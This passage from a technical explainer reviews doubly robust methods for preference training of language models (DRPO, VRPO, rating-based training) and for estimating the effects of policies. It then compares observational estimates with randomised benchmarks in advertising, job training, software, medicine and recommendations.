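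The general preference model clearly helped. If the correction fully repaired a wrong preference model, the choice of model would matter little, so this result is consistent with clipping having weakened the correction.

### The penalty still uses the estimated reference policy

DRPO's training objective is the estimated win probability minus a penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the distance from $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The correction does not apply to the penalty. If $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is wrong, the penalty pulls the new policy towards the wrong policy, even if the preference model is perfect.

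Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and 55% of people prefer A. With Xu and colleagues' setting of $\lambda = 0.04$ and the correct reference policy in the penalty, the trained policy would give A 78% of the time. If the estimated reference policy wrongly gave A only 20% of the time, the trained policy would give A 47% of the time and so favour the less popular answer.

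The theorem deals with this by letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero as the number of records grows. In practice, developers keep $\lambda$ above zero because the penalty stops the model from exploiting errors in $\hat g$. At a fixed $\lambda$, a strong preference can still outweigh the distortion. If 75% of people preferred A in this example, the trained policy would give A 99% of the time with either reference policy. The distortion affects the policy most when people are nearly indifferent between two answers, and a wrong choice then does little harm. Long answers may be an exception. An error of about 10% on each of 50 tokens can make an answer seem 117 times less likely than it was, and the penalty can then cancel an advantage of 19 percentage points in win probability.

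### Labels as the standard of truth

The correction compares predictions with labels, so it treats the raters' choices as correct. Random mistakes do limited damage. If a tenth of labels are flipped at random, a true win probability of $p$ appears as $0.1+0.8p$. The policies keep their order, but the differences between them shrink, which makes the penalty relatively stronger.

Consistent mistakes, such as a habit of picking longer answers, are worse. Even if a developer had a better preference model, perhaps from experts, that favoured a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one, the residuals would push the estimate back towards the long answer. With the right reference policy and unclipped weights, the better model would make no difference to the estimate in a large sample. This is the same problem as using a trial result to predict recovery and then "correcting" the prediction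 with confounded hospital records.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DRPO would probably do better on the conversations with a preference model that allows for wrong labels. That may well be true when clipping is tight, because the direct part then dominates. Without clipping, the correction would mostly undo the effect of changing the model. A developer who distrusts the raters therefore has to fix the labels as well as the preference model.

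### Less noise around the same answer

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use similar components for a different purpose. Their *variance-reduced preference optimisation* (VRPO) keeps a simple reward-based model with parameters $\theta$, such as the one in DPO, and adds a more flexible preference model to make the estimate of $\theta$ less noisy.

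Let $\ell_\theta(z;y_1,y_2)$ be the usual *loss*, which is large when the simple model predicts a label badly. Let $\hat\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2)$ be the loss that the flexible model expects for that pair before seeing the label. VRPO minimises the average of

$$\ell_\theta(z;y_1,y_2)-\hat\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2)+\mathbb E_{y_1^*,y_2^*\sim\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat\ell_\theta(y_1^*,y_2^*)\big].$$

The starred answers are new ones that the reference policy generates for the same prompt. Human labels cost much more than new answers, so the developers can average over many generated answers instead of relying on the two that people happened to see. If the reference policy is right, the second and third terms cancel on average, whatever the flexible model predicts. If the flexible model is right instead, the first two terms cancel on average, and the third fits $\theta$ to accurate simulated labels.

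Either model can thus be wrong, but this double robustness requires that the simple reward-based model be able to represent the truth. If it cannot, VRPO with the right reference policy converges to the same wrong rewards as the ordinary method. In the circular example, it would still give A, B and C equal scores. In Ye and colleagues' theorem, the loss from the simple model's wrong form is identical for both methods, and VRPO reduces only the additional loss from noise. The reduction is zero in large samples if the simple model is right, and also if the reference policy always gives the same answer.

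DRPO deals with a false Bradley–Terry model by changing the target to one that does not depend on the model, while VRPO keeps the original target and estimates it more precisely.

Ye and colleagues also used deliberately wrong models in the film-review task. Their wrong preference model predicted the exact opposite of the true preferences, which is a harder test than random predictions. With rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy scored about 0.95 at most settings when both models were right, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was wrong, and below 0.8 when both were wrong. The method still worked with reversed predictions, which is good evidence for the cancellation described above.

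The researchers compared VRPO on the conversation data with eight other preference-training methods and with the model before preference training. They report that GPT-4o-mini chose VRPO's replies over DPO's in 77–81% of cases. Against Dr. DPO, a method designed for wrong labels, the figure was 53–64%, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the replies. VRPO used a *hinge loss*, unlike DPO, but this doesn't explain its success, because DPO with the same loss did worse than ordinary DPO.

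Both papers also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a collection of general instructions unlike the training conversations. GPT-4-Turbo compared each method's answers with those of the model before preference training. The papers report identical figures for seven competing methods, so their results can go in one table. The first column adjusts for answer length.

| Method | Win rate, adjusted for length | Plain win rate |
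|---|---|---|
| VRPO | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 92.2% | 90.9% |
| rDPO | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| DRPO | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| cDPO | 85.1% | 84.3% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| DPO with hinge loss | 80.6% | 79.5% |
| IPO | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| ORPO | 75.9% | 53.9% |
| CPO | 73.6% | 71.3% |

On these conversations, DRPO's lead over plain DPO is small. VRPO and Dr. DPO did much better, although both keep the Bradley–Terry framework. Reducing noise and allowing for wrong labels seem to have mattered more here than using a target that allows circular preferences, but the order may differ on other data. On the Reddit summaries, where the reference policy was wrong, VRPO still beat DPO, but by less than on the conversations. One would expect this of a method whose main guarantee requires a correct reference policy.

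### Ratings instead of comparisons

In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) proposed what they describe as the first doubly robust method for training language models. It uses ratings, where each record contains a text and one reader's numerical response, such as a score out of 100. They argue that such data are far more common than comparisons. Because a rating is a recorded reward, the ordinary doubly robust formula applies directly.

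Readers who choose their own texts create unobserved confounding. People who use hate speech, for instance, are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model that learns from their ratings may conclude that readers in general like such posts. Lin and colleagues therefore rely on data in which researchers assigned texts to readers at random. They want to maximise the average response to a new policy's texts, and estimate it as

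$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\hat\mu(y_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(y_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{\pi(\tilde y_j)}{\pi_0(\tilde y_j)}\,\hat r(\tilde y_j).$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated probability of each text in the experiment. The texts $\tilde y_j$ come from a fixed language model $\pi_0$, so the developers don't have to produce new texts after every training step. The estimate is unbiased if $\hat\mu$ or $\hat r$ is right. Lin and colleagues say that $\hat\mu$ is always right because the experiment fixes the true probabilities, and that $\hat r$ can therefore safely come from a large confounded data set.

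That argument has a gap. If an experiment assigns texts at random from a list of 1,000, each has a probability of 1/1,000 and every other text has a probability of zero. A language model can write texts that are not on the list, so overlap fails. Lin and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter in practice. In their tests, they estimated $\hat\mu$ with a language model trained on the experiment's texts instead of using the known probabilities. This spreads probability over similar texts and makes the method usable, but $\hat\mu$ can then be wrong, like any fitted model.

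The experiments compared four versions of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on two sets of texts. One version only imitated the texts, one used the reward model alone, one used weighting alone and one was doubly robust. GPT-4 judged the responses to 2,000 prompts per data set. On social-media comments that people had labelled as hateful or not, the doubly robust version was significantly better than imitation and the reward model alone. It also did better than weighting alone, but that difference was slightly too small to be statistically significant.

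The second data set came from an experiment on speeches about the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. Weighting alone did best, with an estimated average response of 26.0, followed by the doubly robust version at 25.2, imitation at 24.5 and the reward model alone at 22.3. Readers' responses were hard to predict from the texts, and a poor reward model can add more noise than it removes. These averages were estimated with the doubly robust formula, so they are not an independent measure.

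In a further test, Lin and colleagues trained the reward model on responses with the sign reversed, so that it predicted low scores for the most persuasive texts. The policy that relied on this model alone became significantly worse, while the doubly robust policy improved. This supports the claim that the doubly robust method protects against a wrong reward model. However, the theory gives no reason for a reversed reward model to help, and Lin and colleagues do not explain the improvement. Chance differences between training runs may be as large as the effects in this test.

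### Language models as judges

All three teams used language models to judge the trained policies, and a judge's standard can differ from that of the raters whose preferences the policies were trained on. For the Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear and kept the main idea. The human raters may not have had this instruction, which favours methods that happen to produce short summaries.

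The judge can also miss factual errors. In one post, some pupils spent about two weeks looking for a new boy. DRPO's summary says four weeks, and DPO's says about four years. GPT-4o-mini rightly preferred DRPO's summary, but praised it for clearly conveying the main concern and did not mention its error about the time.

Lin and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, against 600 judgements that thirty people made on 200 pairs of texts about Hong Kong. They measured agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.17 between people and 0.22 between people and GPT-4. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for a human judge.

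The low agreement between people matters just as much. If each answer in a pair wins about half the time, a kappa of 0.17 means that two people agree on only 58 or 59 pairs out of 100. On such a task, even the best possible preference model would predict an individual label only slightly better than a coin toss, and a policy could win many comparisons without giving any one reader much better answers.

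## Checks against randomised experiments and live systems

Outside a simulation, an analyst can't see whether the reward model or the behaviour model is accurate enough for a doubly robust estimate to be right. Researchers can test the estimate on questions that have both a randomised experiment and records in which people or systems chose the actions freely. They apply the estimator to the records alone and compare its answer with the experimental result. If the two agree, apart from sampling error, either at least one model was accurate enough and the records included the variables that affected both the actions and the rewards, or the errors happened to cancel.

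Most of these comparisons concern an average treatment effect, the value of treating everybody minus the value of treating nobody. Some average only over the people who received the treatment. These averages are easier to get right than a policy that treats only some people, because such a policy depends on how the effect differs between groups.

### Advertisements on Facebook

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 randomised tests of advertising on Facebook, with 1,673 measured outcomes. In each test, Facebook randomly split an advertiser's target audience into a test group, which could see the ad, and a control group, which could not. In the median test, 77% of the test group saw the ad. Whether a person saw it depended on how often they visited Facebook and on the auctions for advertising slots. The researchers could therefore set the control group aside and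 treat the test group as observational data, comparing people who saw the ad with people who did not.

The researchers had more than 5,000 items of information about each person, including age, interests, earlier purchases and Facebook's prediction of whether the ad would work. They used deep neural networks for the behaviour model and the outcome model, and put the cross-fitted predictions into a doubly robust formula, a method known as *double machine learning*. For comparison, they also tried a method that uses only a behaviour model and compares people with similar propensities.

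The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which an ad raised the rate at which people took some action. The last column gives the median error of the doubly robust estimate in percentage points. This error is larger than the gap between the median lifts because the estimates for individual campaigns were widely scattered.

| Outcome | Experiment | Behaviour model only | Doubly robust | Doubly robust, median error |
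|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 |
| Middle, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 |

The doubly robust estimate differed significantly from the experimental estimate in about three quarters of cases. In roughly a fifth of cases, it was further from the experimental estimate than a raw comparison of people who saw the ad with people who did not.

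Small absolute errors in a predicted purchase rate can produce large errors in lift. Suppose 42 of every 10,000 people who see an ad buy the product, and 40 would have bought it without the ad. The lift is 5%. If the models predict that only 34 would have bought it without the ad, the estimated lift is 24%.

An advertiser who only wants to know which campaigns work best needs estimates that rank them correctly, even if they are inaccurate. For early outcomes, the median doubly robust estimate rose from 23% in the decile of tests with the smallest lifts to 281% in the decile with the largest. For late outcomes, the median estimates showed no clear order across the lowest seven deciles.

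Gordon and colleagues regard this as "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". Each auction depends on rival bids, remaining budgets and constantly updated predictions, and Facebook does not keep all of this data for later analysis. Most of the researchers' information about users dated from the Sunday before the campaign. Their explanation is plausible, and more accurate outcome models did not consistently give smaller errors. But they chose the networks' settings on a random subset of the tests and used the same settings for all the others, so poorly fitted models may also have contributed to the errors.

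### Job training

The best-known benchmark is Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of the National Supported Work programme, which offered up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects. The programme randomly assigned applicants to training or a control group. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from national surveys and found that the statistical methods of his time could not reproduce the experimental results.

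Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with modern estimators, including doubly robust ones. Their main sample had 185 male trainees and 260 men from the experimental control group. The nonexperimental comparison men came from two surveys, 15,922 from the CPS and 2,490 from the PSID. The behaviour model here estimates whether a man with a given history came from the programme or from the survey.

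The trainees had earned an average of about $1,500 in 1975, compared with about $14,000 in the CPS group and $19,000 in the PSID group. A plain comparison suggests that training reduced 1978 earnings by $8,497 or $15,204, depending on the survey, but the experiment showed a gain of $1,794.

Imbens and Xu also *trimmed* the data, dropping people with no close counterpart in the other group. They applied the same limits to the experimental data, so the benchmark changed too.

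| Survey group | Experimental benchmark | Estimates from the survey group |
|---|---|---|
| CPS, all | $1,794 | All positive, with a doubly robust one close to the benchmark |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | All around the benchmark |
| PSID, all | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420, with a doubly robust one closest |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | All negative, but too imprecise to rule out the benchmark |

Imbens and Xu doubt that the CPS results are the success they appear to be. They ran a *placebo test*, which estimates a treatment's effect on something it could not have changed, in this case earnings in 1975, before training began. The estimated effect was close to zero with the experimental control group, but with the survey groups every estimator gave a large negative effect, even after trimming.

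A failed placebo test does not prove that the main estimate is wrong. The test has to leave out 1975 earnings and employment as explanatory variables, but the main analysis includes them, and they may be what makes the groups comparable. Still, an analyst without the experiment would have had no good reason to trust the CPS estimate. On LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings, most modern estimates were negative, although the experiment showed a gain of $886.

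Estimates of the effect on different kinds of trainee were much less accurate than estimates of the average effect. In the experiment, they ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. With the full CPS group, they ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, and were negative for more than a quarter of trainees. A policy based on the full CPS estimates would have refused training to many men who probably benefited. Trimming made the two sets of estimates roughly agree, though the CPS range was still nearly twice as wide.

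### A software feature that users could switch on

In a more recent benchmark, the randomised and observational groups are more closely matched, and people in the observational group made a real choice. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of computers, while other users could switch it on themselves. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) compares the two groups. Only 4.5% of the users who had the choice switched the feature on, and they used their computers more often and more intensively than the rest.

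Young and Dillon studied two outcomes, whose details Microsoft keeps secret. One was a general measure of the computer's performance. For this outcome, all five methods of estimating the effect from the records, including ordinary linear regression, had confidence intervals that contained the experimental result after trimming. Without trimming, only the doubly robust interval contained it.

The result also depended on how carefully the models were fitted. Flexible models with default settings often predicted new cases worse than linear regression. With the worst of these models, the doubly robust estimate was no better than a raw comparison of users with and without the feature. In general, the better the models predicted new cases, the closer the estimate was to the experimental result. An analyst can therefore lose the benefit of double robustness by fitting both models badly, even when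 the records contain all the information needed.

Microsoft had designed the feature to change the second outcome, and in the experiment the feature made that outcome 43 percentage points less likely. The best estimate from the voluntary users was 54 points, hardly different from the raw comparison, and the other methods also overestimated the effect. Young and Dillon suspect that a missing factor affected both this outcome and the choice to switch on the feature. Success on one outcome therefore doesn't guarantee success on another, even when the analysis uses the same records and the same model of users' choices.

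Estimates from the records did rank the groups of computers correctly by size of effect, which is enough for a policy that can switch on the feature for only a fixed number of computers. A policy that has to judge whether the benefit is large enough to justify using the feature also needs accurate estimates of the effect's size. In the group with the smallest effect, the experiment showed a fall of 23 points, but the estimate from the records was 41. If the feature were worth switching on only for a fall of more than 30 points, a policy learned from the records would wrongly include this group.

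### Medical records and clinical trials

Medical researchers often make such comparisons through *target trial emulation*. They write a trial protocol that specifies who is eligible, which treatments to compare and when follow-up starts, and then apply it to routine records. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, reports "estimate agreement" in 69% of comparisons and "standardised difference agreement" in 79%. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* defines estimate agreement as an estimate from the records that lies within the trial's 95% confidence interval, and standardised difference agreement as no significant difference between the two estimates.

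Imprecise studies pass both tests easily. If a trial finds that a drug raises recovery by 5 points, with an interval from −1 to 11, an estimate of 10 points counts as agreement despite being twice the trial's estimate. The results also concern average effects, so they are weak evidence about policies that treat different patients differently.

The review also cites less favourable work by Hemkens and colleagues, who chose observational studies published before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, these studies clearly overestimated the effects of treatment. For mortality, the ratio between the observational and trial estimates averaged 1.31, where 1 would mean agreement. Studies published before the trial are in one way a fairer test, because researchers who already know a trial's result may, perhaps without noticing, adjust their analysis until it matches. Weaker study designs could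 also explain the difference.

Before blaming confounding for a mismatch between the trial and the records, researchers have to check that both answer the same question. *Endocrine therapies and mortality risk in postmenopausal women with breast cancer* argues that the comparison is otherwise irrelevant, even if the results agree. Matching the questions is difficult when an outcome combines several events. In *Trastuzumab in early curative breast cancer*, Voelskow, Garcia-Albeniz and colleagues (2025) give disease-free survival as an example from their work with Swedish registers.

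Mistakes in study design can cause more disagreement with randomised experiments than confounding does, according to *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*. Suppose an analyst counts patients as treated from admission, although they received the drug on the third day. Everyone in the treated group must have survived until then, so the drug looks better than it is. A better reward model or behaviour model won't correct this.

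### Known probabilities on a shopping website

In all these benchmarks, researchers had to estimate the propensities. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) tested the easier case of known propensities. ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion website, ran two recommendation policies for a week in November 2019 and chose between them at random each time it displayed items. One policy picked items at random. The other, *Thompson sampling*, favoured items that had attracted more clicks but kept some randomness. The researchers calculated the propensities by simulating each policy.

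The test used records from Thompson sampling to estimate the random policy's click rate, then compared the estimate with the rate the policy actually achieved. The actual rate was 3.5 clicks per 1,000 displays for the full range of clothes, 5.1 for men's clothes and 4.8 for women's. The table gives typical errors, also in clicks per 1,000 displays, for samples of 10,000 and 300,000 records. The last row is for a version of the doubly robust estimator that shrinks large weights.

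| Estimator | Full range, 10,000 | Full range, 300,000 | Men's, 10,000 | Men's, 300,000 | Women's, 10,000 | Women's, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.80 | 1.03 | 3.04 | 0.77 | 2.67 | 0.82 |
| Weighting | 1.90 | 0.49 | 3.68 | 0.79 | 3.16 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | 1.20 | 0.48 | 3.75 | 0.61 | 3.06 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust, shrunken weights | 0.77 | 0.32 | 3.73 | 0.46 | 3.05 | 0.56 |

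With 300,000 records, the standard doubly robust estimate was typically off by 12% to 17% of the true click rate. That was far better than the results for Facebook ads, but the two policies differed by only about 1.5 clicks per 1,000 displays, so the error was a third to a half of the difference the company wants to measure. With 10,000 records, the error was larger than that difference for both men's clothes and women's clothes, and the direct method did better.

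Much of this error is noise, because clicks are rare. The analysis also assumes that a click on one item does not depend on the items next to it, which Saito and colleagues acknowledge may be false. Neither confounding nor a badly estimated behaviour model can explain the errors.

Shrinking the weights helped most with large samples, but analysts must choose how much to shrink them. For the full range of clothes, an automatic method chose a setting whose error was about 30% higher than that of the best setting tried. When the researchers reversed the roles of the two policies, the same method found the best setting. They conclude that analysts still need a reliable way to choose an estimator from the data. Because the data cover only two policies, they also can't be used to test how well an estimator would pick the best of many.

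### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A hospital that wants to use a policy learned from its records usually has no experiment to compare it with. It can still check for the problems that caused mismatches between estimates and observed results elsewhere.

| Possible cause | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A badly posed question | Write the protocol of the ideal trial first | Differences in how doctors record outcomes |
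| Poor overlap | Look at the spread of propensities and the largest weights | Gaps that a rigid behaviour model smooths over |
| Wrong models | Test predictions on new cases and compare several models | Information missing from the records |
| Unobserved confounding | Run placebo tests | Hidden factors that do not affect the placebo outcome |

A placebo test is informative about confounding only after the analyst has dealt with poor overlap and bad models, because either can also make the test fail. For the diuretics policy, the hospital could use a creatinine reading from two days before the decision as the placebo outcome. If the dose cut appears to change that reading, even after careful adjustment for the rest of the record, the groups probably differ in some way that the models do not capture. Imbens and Xu found that placebo tests passed in a study of lottery winners that had data on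 six years of earlier earnings, which suggests that a long history helps with both adjustment and testing.

In the Windows data, all five methods agreed on the targeted outcome and all were wrong. Methods that use the same incomplete records will share the same bias, so agreement between them shows only that the choice of model hardly matters.

A model's predictive accuracy also does not reliably show whether the resulting estimate is right. In the Windows data, the model of the targeted outcome for users with the feature was barely better than guessing, which was a useful warning. But the models of general performance explained only 13% of the variation, and the estimates based on them were right. Very high accuracy in the behaviour model is a sign of poor overlap.

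Young and Dillon found that a common sensitivity analysis was misleading. The analysis calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. For general performance, a factor that explained 1.3% of the remaining variation in both users' choices and the outcome would have been enough. For the targeted outcome, the figure was 75%. An analyst would therefore have doubted the estimate for general performance, which was right, and trusted the one for the targeted outcome, which was wrong by 11 points. The targeted estimate seemed reliable because the effect was so large that almost nothing could have reduced it to zero. Young and Dillon recommend also asking what would reduce the effect below the cost of treatment.

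They also found that a hidden factor with the same influence as total device use, the strongest recorded confounder for general performance, would have changed the targeted estimate by only about one point. Gao and Yin's suggestion to set $\Gamma$ by comparison with recorded variables could fail in the same way if the missing factor matters far more than any recorded one.

When a trial covers some of the patients, an analyst can look for groups in which its results differ from those estimated from the records. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes methods that find such groups automatically, and others that detect hidden confounding by comparing several observational studies. It also cites work by Fawkes and colleagues on fundamental limits to using a trial to confirm or refute observational results.

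The most direct check is a small randomised test of the policy itself. A hospital could show the recommendations for a random half of its cases, as the Dane County trial did with risk scores shown to judges. Such a test needs fewer patients if the analysis accounts for how often the new policy agrees with current care. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) develops this idea for live comparisons of two policies. If the policies differ for only a fifth of patients, the outcomes of the other four fifths add only noise to the comparison. If the test also randomises some of the doses within limits that the doctors consider safe, the hospital will know the propensities for those doses exactly when it evaluates its next policy.
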